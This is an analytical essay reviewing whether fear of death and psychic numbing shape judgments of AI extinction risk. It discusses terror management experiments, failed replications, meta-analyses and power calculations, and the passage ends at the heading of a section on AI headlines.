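# Mortality Salience and Psychic Numbing in Expert and Public Judgments of AI Extinction Risk

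## The claim that people avoid the thought of extinction

Writers on AI risk borrow two ideas from psychology, mortality salience and psychic numbing, to explain how people judge the possibility of human extinction. Mortality salience is the state of having just been reminded of one's own death. In the laboratory, the reminder is usually a short writing task. Psychic numbing is a weakening of feeling in the face of mass death. Psychologists developed both ideas decades ago for other purposes, including to understand how people in Hiroshima kept going after the atomic bomb and why the world stands by during genocides.

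Applied to AI, the ideas of mortality salience and psychic numbing support an avoidance hypothesis, that people understate, ignore or fail to act on extinction risk because the thought of it is threatening. The hypothesis doesn't cover people who read the arguments and find them weak, or who ignore the risk because they are preoccupied with more immediate problems, such as paying rent.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a group of campaigners and policy researchers, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off psychological defences, so most of the public will dismiss it. They write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". They make an exception for people who already work on AI safety, whom they consider unusual in being able to think about mass death and stay effective.

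### Where the idea came from

The claim draws partly on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973), which calls the fear of death "a mainspring of human activity" and argues that people spend much of that activity denying that death is their final destiny. Becker thought the fear continues to affect people after they repress it, and he traced love, art, bigotry and the worship of strongmen to it. The book won a Pulitzer Prize but contains no data, and The New Republic's *The One Percent's Fear of Death Is Wreaking Havoc on the World* points out that it does not cite a single study or survey.

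The social psychologists Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory, which holds that people keep death anxiety down by defending their culture's values and their own self-esteem. After journals repeatedly rejected their work, an editor explained that nobody would take the ideas seriously without evidence. They tested the theory by reminding people of death and then asking them to judge something else, such as an offender. In their summary of the theory in *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, Heidenreich, Noyon and colleagues (2021) call the defences "little more than elaborate forms of denial". But Solomon told the interview site Five Books that nobody in this tradition thinks the fear of death is the only reason people do things.

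Becker wrote about a person's own death and about culture as a way of outliving it, and none of this work was about extinction. Extinction would also destroy the culture that, according to the theory, consoles people when they think of dying. One could argue from the theory that people contemplating extinction would defend their culture harder, or that they would find the defence useless. This is a reason for caution in applying ideas about personal death to extinction.

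In 1962, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton found that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study of Hiroshima in the seventeen years since the bombing, according to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, a history of Cold War psychology. His own study introduced the term "psychic numbing", which he later extended to everyone who lives with nuclear weapons. In a 2022 interview with Carroll about the war in Ukraine, Lifton defined numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel" and added that the mind instinctively shies away from the prospect of nuclear war. He thought that some fear is appropriate and that people who lose it are in more danger.

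In an interview for Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, Lifton said that people had taken in the fact that hydrogen bombs could end the world and then pushed it out of awareness. He declined to call this "pure denial" because he thought people still recognized the danger in some part of their minds.

Lifton's evidence for numbing in the nuclear age was largely interpretive. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (1987), he read the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield, as a denial that everyone is vulnerable. Yet a person could favour the shield simply because they expected it to work, and Lifton himself granted that it might stop some missiles. The same essay also describes expert advice that points the other way. In 1956 a panel advising the American government on how the public would respond to the threat of annihilation warned against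 stressing that threat, because awareness of it would make most people want to avoid nuclear war "no matter what the cost". The panel was giving an opinion and had measured nothing, but it worried that the thought of extinction would lead people to demand prevention.

The psychologist Paul Slovic took over Lifton's term and changed its meaning. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2023, first published in 2007), Slovic asks why decent people ignore genocide. He argues that a death toll calls up no image, and that without an image people feel little and so do little. Fear has little part in this explanation. Lifton's rescue workers in Hiroshima turned off a feeling that would have overwhelmed them, whereas Slovic's newspaper reader never had the feeling. The two accounts lead to opposite advice, because a frightened person may need less vivid warnings, while someone who feels little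 may need more vivid ones.

Later writers have combined the two. Lemeshko, in *Psychic Numbing and Climate Change*, applies the term to Australians after the bushfires of 2019–2020 and draws on an account in which a flood of statistics, a sense of helplessness and a readiness to ignore the event are all part of the same numbing. Anyone who reads the term in an essay on AI has to work out which of these the writer means.

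Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, applied the idea of avoidance to extinction itself in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He listed reasons why people who hear of such a risk might do nothing. Most are ordinary errors of judgment, which arise, for instance, because humanity has no past extinction to remember and people have seen many films in which the world survives. He gave avoidance one sentence near the end of the list, suggesting that the prospect is so unpleasant that people may look for arguments that humanity will survive without searching as frantically for arguments that it won't. Elsewhere in the chapter, he described people who would never hurt a child but who, when they hear of a threat to the species, say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. They seemed to him to place extinction in a "separate magisterium",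 closer to myth than to any particular person's death. He called this an anecdotal observation and noted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed.

### Probability, badness and response

The claim that people "underreact" to extinction risk can mean that they underestimate its probability, underestimate how bad extinction would be, or do too little about it. In a hypothetical example that separates these meanings, four people consider extinction by AI this century. The unit of badness is a disaster that kills 800,000 people, Slovic's figure for deaths in the Rwandan genocide.

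| | Probability of extinction | Badness | Probability × badness | Yearly gift to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | $200 |
| Ben | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | $2 |
| Carla | 10% | 100 | 10 | $2 |
| David | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | $0 |

Anna counts every life equally. About 8 billion people are alive, so she considers extinction 10,000 times as bad as the smaller disaster, leaving future generations aside. She gives twenty cents for each unit in the fourth column. Ben differs from her only in the probability.

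Carla shows scope insensitivity, which means that people's valuations or responses change little when the number of lives or the size of the harm changes greatly. Her figure follows a rule that Slovic borrows from the study of the senses, ψ = Φ^β, where ψ is the felt intensity, Φ is the strength of the stimulus, and β is usually below one. If β is 0.5, a light four times as strong looks twice as bright, and 10,000 times as many deaths feel 100 times as bad.

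Ben and Carla both give $2, so a fundraiser who saw only their gifts could not tell which one reflected a low probability estimate and which a flat valuation. Ben's estimate may also be right, since the example doesn't establish that 10% is correct. A low estimate is an error only if the evidence supports a higher one.

David agrees with Anna about everything but gives nothing. He may think that no gift would help, or he may be waiting to see what others do. Yudkowsky retells an experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke came into a room from under a door. Of the people who sat there alone, 75% left to report it, but when three unsuspecting participants sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. The usual explanation, which doesn't depend on the fear of death, is that each person saw that the others looked calm and took this as evidence that nothing was wrong.

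The three quantities are logically separate, but feelings can link people's judgments of them. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues that Yudkowsky also describes, people who learned that a technology had large benefits came to think it less risky, although the information had no bearing on risk. Yudkowsky had noticed something similar in himself when he expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and at first felt "not the least anxiety" about it. Enthusiasm alone can produce a low estimate of danger. Numbness might similarly lower people's probability estimates as well as their concern, but that claim would need separate evidence.

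### What each mechanism predicts

If denial explains how people judge extinction risk, they should underestimate the probability of extinction, avoid information about it, and demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. Yudkowsky borrows a description of this last habit from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in which a person asks whether the evidence compels them to believe an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to believe a welcome one. Denial should also affect how people judge other deadly risks. Someone who dismisses extinction by AI but worries about nuclear war is not avoiding the thought of death in general, since either would kill them.

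Numbing in Lifton's sense would produce different evidence. A numbed person can give a pollster a substantial probability, and even defend it, while feeling little and changing nothing, so they would share Anna's beliefs but behave like David.

Worldview defence means judging people more harshly when they attack one's culture or values, and more warmly when they praise them. Terror management theorists expect it to increase after a reminder of death. Its effect on estimates of AI risk would depend on what a person's group believes about AI. Some people see technical progress as the measure of human greatness, and a few hope it will save them from death. The New Republic describes one entrepreneur, Bryan Johnson, who denies that he will die and talks of a perfect AI copy of himself. A reminder of death might lower such people's estimates of the danger, but raise estimates in groups where concern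 about AI marks a person as serious.

A death reminder could move enthusiasts' and worriers' estimates of AI extinction risk in opposite directions, and the two shifts can cancel out. If enthusiasts fall from 4% to 2% while an equal number of worriers rise from 20% to 22%, the average stays at 12%, and a researcher who looked only at the average would report no effect. Researchers can detect this kind of bias only if they record what people think of AI beforehand and analyse the two groups separately.

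Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value saving lives about the same however many are at stake. By itself, it doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who would pay about as much to save a million lives as to save 8 billion may put the chance of extinction at one in a million or at one in two. Compassion fade is a stronger pattern, in which sympathy or giving falls as the number of victims rises. It also doesn't show what people expect to happen.

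### What would count as evidence

In the most direct test, researchers randomly assign people to a reminder of death or a neutral task, then ask them about AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the reminder and chance differences. The reminder contains no information about machine learning, so if it changes people's estimates of AI risk, the change is not a response to evidence.

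Researchers can also show one group a message about extinction. This is closer to real life, but the results are harder to interpret because the message contains arguments as well as a threat. Readers may raise their estimates of the risk because they learned something, or lower them because they found the arguments poor. A useful comparison message would warn of a serious but nonlethal harm, with equally strong support. It also helps to check whether the message made readers think of death. Psychologists do this by measuring death-thought accessibility, which is how readily death-related words occur to people, for example whether they complete COFF__ as "coffin" or "coffee".

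If a clean experiment found that a death reminder lowered the average estimate from 8% to 6%, it would show a bias of two percentage points under those conditions, but not whether 8% was any nearer the truth. Yudkowsky similarly warns that anyone who accuses others of a psychological error should first show that those people have the facts wrong. The yearly chance of an asteroid strike, for example, comes from astronomy and the historical record. Publication bias also inflates the average published effect, because journals and authors tend to publish positive results and leave null ones unpublished.

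Surveys of opinion are far more common than experiments of this kind, but an average answer cannot show whether people avoid the thought of extinction. A mean of 5% could arise because everyone weighed the matter and arrived at 5%, because everyone privately leaned towards 10% but shrank from that figure and answered 5%, or because half answered zero and half 10%. Errors about flood risk can be detected because insurers know roughly how often rivers rise and can see people refusing policies that cost less than the expected loss. No such record exists for extinction. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, earned those records on questions that have since resolved, but the extinction question will never resolve in a way that lets anyone score their forecasts.

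The way a survey asks for a probability can also affect the answer. People may give a different estimate when asked for a percentage than when asked for "1 in how many." Many surveys, including one of 2,778 AI researchers, group extinction together with disempowerment, a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future that people might survive.

Trippenbach and colleagues take it as confirmation of psychological barriers that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low and that both experts and the public call catastrophe unlikely. But besides the avoidance of death, they name two other barriers that could each produce the same pattern, a poor grasp of exponential growth and a lack of personal experience to connect with the threat. Simply believing that the risk is small could produce it too. In their polls, around 60% of people were also concerned about losing control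 of AI, which is hard to reconcile with widespread denial. Existential risk was the weakest theme in their own message test of 1,063 respondents, but a ranking of themes doesn't show why.

They also discuss a case that counts against the role they give to the fear of death. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, showed its audience mass death, and they credit it with changing public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because Hiroshima and the Second World War were still in living memory. If that is right, the missing element in AI warnings is a connection to something people have lived through, and the fear of death explains much less of the public's indifference than they suppose.

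## Reminders of death and what they change

In a typical mortality salience experiment, researchers tell participants that the study is about personality and give them several questionnaires. In one of these, half of them describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and write down what they think will happen to their body when they die. The others answer the same questions about something unpleasant but survivable, usually dental pain. Everyone then spends a few minutes on a filler task, such as a mood checklist or a bland article. Finally, they judge something that has no obvious connection with death, such as an essay that criticizes their country or an offender awaiting trial.

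Hundreds of experiments follow this design. The ones described here did not ask participants to estimate AI risk, so they provide only indirect evidence about the avoidance hypothesis. They show whether a reminder of death changes people's judgments, and by how much.

### Twenty-two judges

*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) reports the best-known example, which is also one of the earliest. The researchers gave packets of forms to 24 municipal court judges, and 22 returned them. Each packet held personality questionnaires, a mood checklist and the file of a woman charged with prostitution, which a local judge had helped make realistic. The judges had to set her bond, the sum she would have to put up to leave jail before trial. Half of the packets also contained the two questions about death. The judges who answered those questions set an average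 bond of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

Rosenblatt and colleagues chose judges because their training should lead them to decide on the facts and the law. If two questions about death can lead judges to set bonds nine times as high, an AI researcher's training might offer little protection either. But the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in a group of eleven, a single bond of $2,000 would raise the average by about $180. The other judges also wrote about nothing unpleasant, so the comparison couldn't show whether any disagreeable topic would have the same effect. Later experimenters added dental pain to rule that out.

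The team then repeated the experiment with 78 students and analysed the 51 with the most positive or most negative attitudes to prostitution. Students who disapproved of it set an average bond of $414 after writing about death and $78 otherwise. Among the more tolerant students, the averages were $146 and $118, too close to count as a difference. The students did not rate the experimenter lower after writing about death, which suggests they were not simply in a bad mood. In another experiment, a death reminder made students recommend a larger reward for a woman who had risked her safety to turn in a violent mugger.

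These results fit the theory well, since people seemed to defend whatever values they already held. They also give us reason to expect that a death reminder would push AI enthusiasts and AI worriers in opposite directions. However, among students who weren't reminded of death, those who disapproved of prostitution set a lower average bond than the tolerant ones, $78 against $118. That difference is hard to explain except by chance, and the unusually lenient control group accounts for part of the striking contrast.

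### Why the theory needs a delay

In the judges' experiment, only a mood checklist separated the questions about death from the case file. Terror management theorists later regarded such an interval as essential, because they distinguish two kinds of defence. Proximal defences deal with the thought of death directly, by pushing it out of mind, while distal defences deal with it symbolically, by defending one's worldview or bolstering self-esteem.

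Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the supposed sequence. Immediately after the reminder, people suppress thoughts of death without meaning to. Suppression takes mental effort and fails after two to six minutes. The thoughts then become accessible again, and people start defending their worldview. Death-thought accessibility should therefore be low just after the reminder and higher a few minutes later, and an experimenter who asks for a judgment too early should find no worldview defense.

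Proximal defence is the part of the theory closest to the avoidance hypothesis. A person who reads that AI could kill everyone and immediately turns to the sports pages would be showing a proximal defence. Deciding ten minutes later that the scientists who issued the warning were cranks with foreign ideas would be a distal defence.

After an early failure to replicate the effect, the theorists concluded that intense or blatant reminders can interfere with it and that subtle ones work better. Treger and colleagues mention later work in which worldview defence took longer to appear after intense reminders. A headline announcing the end of humanity is a very blatant reminder, so even someone who accepts the theory should hesitate to predict how it will affect a reader in the first few minutes.

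Such refinements may be correct, but they give a defender of the theory several ways to explain a null result, such as a delay that was too short or a reminder that was too strong. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) discusses a related complaint, that the theory can accommodate any finding. Published experiments have linked death reminders to more helping, tolerance and forgiveness, and also to more aggression, punishment and greed. One proposed solution is that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm is uppermost in their minds, so someone who has just been thinking about tolerance becomes more tolerant. This prediction could fail, and Schindler and colleagues pooled 64 results that tested it. They found a modest effect of 0.34 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias in several ways,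 the estimates ran from −0.36 to 0.15, and several were no longer distinguishable from zero.

### From 277 experiments to failed replications

In 2010, Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 mortality salience experiments in a meta-analysis. They found an average correlation of r = 0.35 between receiving a death reminder and showing the predicted response. This is equivalent to a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations between the two groups (Cohen's d). An effect of this size would make the average person reminded of death more defensive than roughly 77% of the control group. Social psychologists would call it moderate to large, and Burke and his co-authors saw no sign that publication bias had produced it.

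Others who examined the same data disagreed. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, noticed that the results clustered just past the threshold for statistical significance. Such a cluster would appear if researchers left null results unpublished or tried several analyses until one reached significance, but not if they sampled honestly. A correction for missing null results reduced the average correlation to 0.22. Schindler and colleagues, including Burke himself, cite a reanalysis that put d between 0.32 and 0.61, depending on how severe the correction was.

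Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues also repeated one of the most influential experiments. In the original, people who had written about death rated an essay arguing that humans are unlike other animals more favorably than a control group did. The effect was very large (d = 1.13) but was based on only 20 people. Among 128 students in Barcelona, the death reminder made almost no difference (d = 0.09). Their ratings closely matched those of the original control group, so the essay seems to have made much the same impression in both countries.

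Klein, Cook and colleagues then made a much larger attempt, *Many Labs 4*, in which 21 American laboratories repeated a classic experiment from 1994. In the original experiment, Americans who imagined their own death preferred a pro-American author to an anti-American one more strongly than people who imagined watching television did. Some laboratories followed a protocol approved by experts in the theory, and others designed their own. More than 2,000 people took part. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, and the project's full title describes this as a failure to replicate "with and without original author involvement".

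The theory's defenders replied quickly. In 2020, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, a founder of the theory, argued that the project had departed from its preregistration, the plan researchers file before collecting data. As they read it, the plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory, because smaller groups have too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect. When they kept only the laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

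They had a fair point about procedure. But a small laboratory produces a noisier estimate, not one biased towards zero, so dropping the small ones should leave the average roughly the same. A large change would suggest either luck or some difference in how carefully the smaller laboratories worked. The experts who advised the project had also suggested that the effect might appear only in white, American-born participants, or only in those who identify strongly with America, and each restriction adds another subset of the data to test.

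Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, responded to the dispute by running the analysis under every combination of the proposed rules, which gave 45 distinct selections of data. They used Bayesian methods, which can distinguish a study that found evidence of no effect from one that was too weak to find anything. In most of the 45 analyses, the data were evidence against a mortality salience effect. The defenders' result is therefore one of the few favourable outcomes among many defensible ones, although the analyses use overlapping data and so are not independent.

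Several other teams have failed to replicate mortality salience effects. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no increase in national patriotism among 101 Norwegians in a laboratory or 784 Americans online. Schindler had earlier found no evidence of worldview defence in three experiments, one with 1,356 participants.

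Treger and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 897 people, intending to reproduce the basic effect and then study what strengthens or weakens it, but they could not reproduce it. Two of the experiments used the bond task from 1989. In one, people who had written about death set an average bond of $383, and the others set $328. In the other, the order reversed, with $244 after the death reminder and $321 after a reminder of dental pain. Neither difference was significant. In a third experiment, people reminded of death were significantly kinder to the writer of an anti-American essay, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

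In one of these experiments, Treger and colleagues asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending, expecting this to provoke as much worldview defence as the thought of one's own death. It affected the bonds they set and their ratings of the essay's author no more than writing about dental pain or losing all one's friends and family did. In a follow-up analysis that took account of age, people who had imagined the end of the world judged the anti-American author more harshly than those who had imagined their own death, but this was a single marginal result among many. The experiment doesn't support the idea that thoughts of extinction provoke worldview defence, but its groups of 40 to 60 people were too small to rule out a modest effect. Other researchers have since used apocalyptic videos instead of a writing task.

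Treger and colleagues reject a "blanket dismissal" of the theory. They paid most participants about 35 cents through an online labour market, and people paid so little may not have thought hard about death. They also did not preregister their studies. But these limits also apply to much of the older literature, which used small student samples without preregistration and nearly always found the effect.

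### Do thoughts of death go away and come back?

A death reminder could fail to change people's judgments because it doesn't make them think about death, or because thoughts of death have little influence on judgment. Most of the failed replications do not show which explanation is right. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, measured thoughts of death in about 3,400 students across 22 laboratories in 11 countries.

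The researchers started from a 2012 experiment by Trafimow and Hughes, which had contradicted terror management theory by finding more death-related thoughts immediately after a reminder of death than after a delay. In their own study, students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to do a word task immediately and the rest to read a short article about a renovated hotel and answer four questions first. In the most common version of the task, students completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become death-related words: buried, dead, grave, killed, skull and coffin. Other students made five words from a jumble of letters, as in the original experiment.

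On the fragment task, students who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six people. On the letter task, the difference was 0.06 words. Results varied a good deal between laboratories, and at Michigan State University, which contributed the most participants, the two groups had identical averages on the fragment task. Overall, though, the results show that writing about death makes death-related words come to mind a little more readily.

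The theory requires thoughts of death to increase after a delay, but here they decreased. Among students who had written about death, those who first read about the hotel produced 0.20 fewer death-related words on the fragment task than those who went straight to it. No laboratory found a significant increase after the delay on that task. The survey software recorded how long each person spent on the hotel article, and Rife and colleagues found no consistent sign that a longer wait brought more thoughts of death. This weighs against the objection that the article was too short for suppression to wear off.

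A simpler explanation that fits these numbers is that writing about any topic makes related words easier to find, and that the effect fades once people turn to something else. Students who had written about gardening might well have completed fragments as "spade" and "seed" for a few minutes. Rife and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest comparing death with other topics to see whether it has any special effect. Their own experiment can't settle this, because it had no fragments to measure how readily the students who wrote about toothache thought of dental words.

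The contradiction matters because the delay was supposed to explain why worldview defence appears late. In a comment on the study, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* describes suppression and rebound as a post hoc assumption that terror management researchers adopted because their effects often appeared only after a delay. Two studies now contradict that assumption, and the comment argues that ignoring the contradiction "trends toward degenerative science". The phrase recalls Imre Lakatos's description of research programmes that survive only because researchers revise them after each awkward result. A defender could reply that worldview defence depends on something other than how easily death words come to mind. That would keep the delay in the theory, but it would leave researchers without a measure of the process that is supposed to cause the defence.

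The study's most important result for the avoidance hypothesis is that it found no suppression. If people reflexively push away the thought of their own death, death-related words should have been hardest to bring to mind right after the students wrote about it, but they were easiest to bring to mind then. However, the students had no choice about the topic, whereas a newspaper reader can avoid an article about extinction by not opening it. A word task given to people who have already written two paragraphs about dying could not detect that kind of avoidance.

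The study's data collection began in spring 2020 and lasted about a year, so the students wrote about death or dental pain during the first waves of COVID-19. Rife and colleagues think that the pandemic may have inflated their results, because death was already on people's minds. It could equally have shrunk them if the news also kept the dental pain group thinking about death, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The pandemic is less likely to explain the effect of the delay, since students in both timing conditions lived through it.

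### Eight hundred studies and two readings

By 2025, the literature had grown beyond Burke's 277 experiments. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, analysed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method, and applied several corrections for publication bias, which gave conflicting results.

Some of the methods rely on the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance. If small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, an analyst can extend the trend to a hypothetical study so large that chance plays no part in it. In this literature, the resulting estimate is zero or slightly below. Other methods estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published and correct for the difference, and these left a positive average effect. Chen and colleagues concluded that at least some of the studies had detected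 a real effect, but that the effects varied widely, most studies were too small, and many individual findings might be spurious. They recommended that researchers planning a replication assume an effect of r = 0.18, about half of Burke's figure, and strictly follow expert advice on the procedure.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack judged the same data more harshly. In *R.I.P Terror Management*, a blog post on Replication Index, he argued that 800 significant results provide no credible evidence for the theory. He used z-curve, a method he helped develop and later explained in a journal article, *An Average Power Primer* (Soto and Schimmack, 2026).

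Z-curve starts from the z-score of each published result, which measures how far the result lies from zero relative to its margin of error. A score beyond 1.96 counts as significant. If the studies had a good chance (80%) of detecting their effects, the z-scores would peak at about 2.8. In the terror management literature, they peak at 1.96 and drop steeply after it. From the shape of that drop, z-curve estimates what percentage of all the studies attempted, published or not, came out significant. The estimate is 8%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 17%. The lower end is what a field with no real effects would produce, since a test of a nonexistent effect comes out significant 5% of the time by chance.

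A formula by the statistician Branko Sorić turns this rate into a ceiling on the share of published findings that are false:

maximum share false = (1/D − 1) × 0.05/0.95

Here D is the proportion of all attempted studies that reach significance. At the most favourable figure, 17%, 170 of every 1,000 studies would be significant. The share of false findings is greatest if the researchers never missed a real effect. In that case, 126 studies found real effects and the other 874 tested for effects that do not exist. About 5% of those 874, or 44, reached significance by chance, so 26% of the 170 significant findings would be false. At the least favourable figure, 5%, the formula gives 100%, meaning that all of the published findings could be false.

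Soto and Schimmack acknowledge that a ceiling of 100% doesn't mean that all the significant results are false positives. They also acknowledge that the model assumes selection for significance is the only distortion, when researchers may also have adjusted their analyses to get significant results. A separate estimate is slightly more favorable to the theory. If the original researchers repeated their significant studies exactly, with new participants, about 19% would be significant again, and the confidence interval, from 12% to 25%, excludes the 5% expected from chance.

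The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Even Chen and colleagues' own methods put the chance of a successful repeat at between 19% and 25%. The camps differ over whether a core of sound experiments exists among the weak ones. Chen and colleagues believe it does, which would make an average over all the studies uninformative. Schimmack replied in his blog post that, apart from 15 results with extremely high z-scores, a model in which every study has the same low power fits about as well. In a later article, he and Soto are more accommodating. They treat the gap between the 8% and the 19% as a sign that studies do vary in power, and suggest that researchers look closely at those 15 results. Nobody can yet identify which terror management experiments are sound, so someone who wants to apply the theory to AI has no reliable finding to start from.

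### How many people it takes

The recommended effect of r = 0.18 shows how poorly equipped most of the experiments were. The formula for converting a correlation into a difference between two equal groups is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.36 / 0.98 ≈ 0.37

so a death reminder would shift the average judgment by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The chance of detecting such a shift depends mainly on d × √(n/2), where n is the number of people in each group. This is the z-score that the experiment should produce on average, and it has to exceed about 1.96 for a significant result.

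Chen and colleagues found that past studies had about 28 people per group. At that size, the expected z-score is 0.37 × √14, or about 1.4, and the experiment has a 27% chance of detecting the effect. They recommend 200 people per group, which raises the expected z-score to about 3.7 and the chance of detecting the effect to 95%.

Small experiments also exaggerate effects. With 28 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.37, every significant result will overstate it by at least 45 percent. In the 1989 study of judges, assuming two groups of 11, the threshold was about 0.89. An experiment that small could report either a very large effect or no significant effect, and journals rarely publish results that aren't significant.

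Schimmack thinks that even studies with 200 people per group would usually fail to find a significant effect. If the effects were real and of a decent size, large studies should have much higher z-scores than small ones, because chance affects their results less. But in published studies, the average z-score was 2.45 with up to 50 participants and only 2.87 with 400 to 1,000. He added this difference of 0.42 to 0.79, his estimate of the true average z-score before selection, to get about 1.21 for a large study. With 200 people per group, that corresponds to an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations.

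| People per group | Chance of a significant result if d = 0.37 | Chance if d = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the judges, if evenly split) | 13% | 6% |
| 28 (average past study) | 27% | 7% |
| 200 (recommended) | 95% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 76% |

Schimmack's calculation is rough. It adds a difference between published studies, which were selected for significance, to an average that is meant to correct for that selection. Many large studies also divide their participants among four or more groups, which lowers their expected z-scores. But Many Labs 4 provides a check that does not depend on z-curve or on journals' publication decisions. Its confidence interval, with an upper limit of 0.17, includes Schimmack's 0.12 and excludes Chen and colleagues' 0.37. The defenders can still answer that too few of its laboratories followed the expert protocol, and Chen and colleagues note that those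 that did found somewhat larger effects. On the present evidence, though, 0.37 looks like an optimistic estimate for worldview defence.

### What an experiment on AI could borrow

The writing task is still usable. It slightly raises death-thought accessibility, and the fragment task can detect the change in a large sample. In a direct test on AI risk, researchers could ask some people for an estimate right after the writing task and others a few minutes later, so they wouldn't have to assume whether a delay is needed.

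The experiment would have to be large. If a reminder lowered the average estimate from 8% to 6%, as in the earlier example, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the effect would be 0.13 standard deviations, close to Schimmack's figure. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 900 people in each group. Testing the theory also requires analysing AI enthusiasts and worriers separately, which would roughly double the number. Surveys of the general public can reach that size, but a sample of AI researchers that large would be much harder to assemble.

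The experiments on death reminders give little support to Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that messages about extinction set off psychological defences. They show with reasonable confidence that people who have just written about dying are slightly more likely to complete COFF__ as "coffin", but large replications have repeatedly failed to find that such reminders also lead to harsher or more distorted judgments. The claim could still be true, since people may avoid frightening news for reasons unrelated to Becker or worldview defence.

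## What people do when shown an extinction threat

In a standard mortality salience experiment, participants imagine dying while the rest of the world carries on. *Apocalypse Now* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2025) added the end of humanity. The researchers showed participants a video that was apocalyptic, destructive but not apocalyptic, or neutral, and combined the videos with a death reminder. They then measured death-thought accessibility and worldview defence.

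Death-related thoughts came most readily to people who received both the apocalyptic video and the death reminder, but that combination also lowered worldview defence. Terror management theory predicts the opposite, because accessible thoughts of death are supposed to trigger the defence.

Rihs and colleagues explain the fall in terms of symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through something that outlasts one's life. A novelist who thinks about dying may take comfort in future readers, and a patriot in their country's future. If humanity is about to end, there will be no readers and no country, so defending the culture brings no comfort. The result suggests that people who contemplate extinction give up on defending their culture rather than defend it harder.

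### How far to trust the video experiment

Rihs and colleagues describe their result as a rise in proximal defences, such as pushing death out of mind, and a fall in distal ones, such as worldview defence. The fall is clear enough, but the rise is harder to see in the data. If these participants were trying to push death out of mind, they were failing, because they had death on their minds more than anyone else in the experiment. A simpler explanation is that they had just received two reminders of death instead of one. In the 22-laboratory study by Rife and colleagues, too, death-related words came most easily right after people wrote about death.

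The fall in worldview defence may have another explanation. A video in which everyone dies may make national differences look petty, so that viewers think of themselves as human beings first and care less about an insult to their country. Researchers could test this against the symbolic immortality account by measuring how much people want to be remembered. If Rihs and colleagues are right, the video should weaken worldview defence most in those who most want to be remembered.

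The destructive video tested whether any upsetting footage would do the same. *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense*, a conference poster by Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2024), reports that it did not produce the pattern of accessible death thoughts with weaker worldview defence. This supports their view that extinction is special. But one effect can be statistically significant while a slightly smaller one is not, so the argument needs a direct test of the difference between the two videos.

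The Bern experiment used three videos, each with and without a death reminder, which makes six groups. Chen and colleagues recommend 200 people per group for research on death reminders, so the experiment would need 1,200 participants. It is also a single study that uses a method with a poor replication record. In contrast to its result, the closest earlier study, by Treger and colleagues, found that people defended their worldviews about as much after writing about the sudden end of all human life as after writing about dental pain. The Bern result is an interesting lead, but another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone builds on it.

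Research on religious belief offers some indirect support for the idea that consolation makes extinction easier to accept. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments in which people who believed in an immortal soul accepted an article about the end of the world more readily than people who didn't. The two groups accepted an unrelated scientific article about equally readily, so the believers were not simply more trusting. The avoidance hypothesis would predict this result if people reject news of extinction because they find it unbearable, since believers have less to fear. However, researchers can't randomly assign belief in a soul, and believers may have accepted the article because they grew up with sermons about the last days and found the idea familiar.

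If the results of Rihs and colleagues hold up, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings of extinction make people defensive. Defensive readers should forget the warning or become hostile to the people who gave it, but the participants kept death in mind and became less protective of their worldview. The experiment did not measure how likely people thought extinction was or what they would do about it.

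### Headlines about AI

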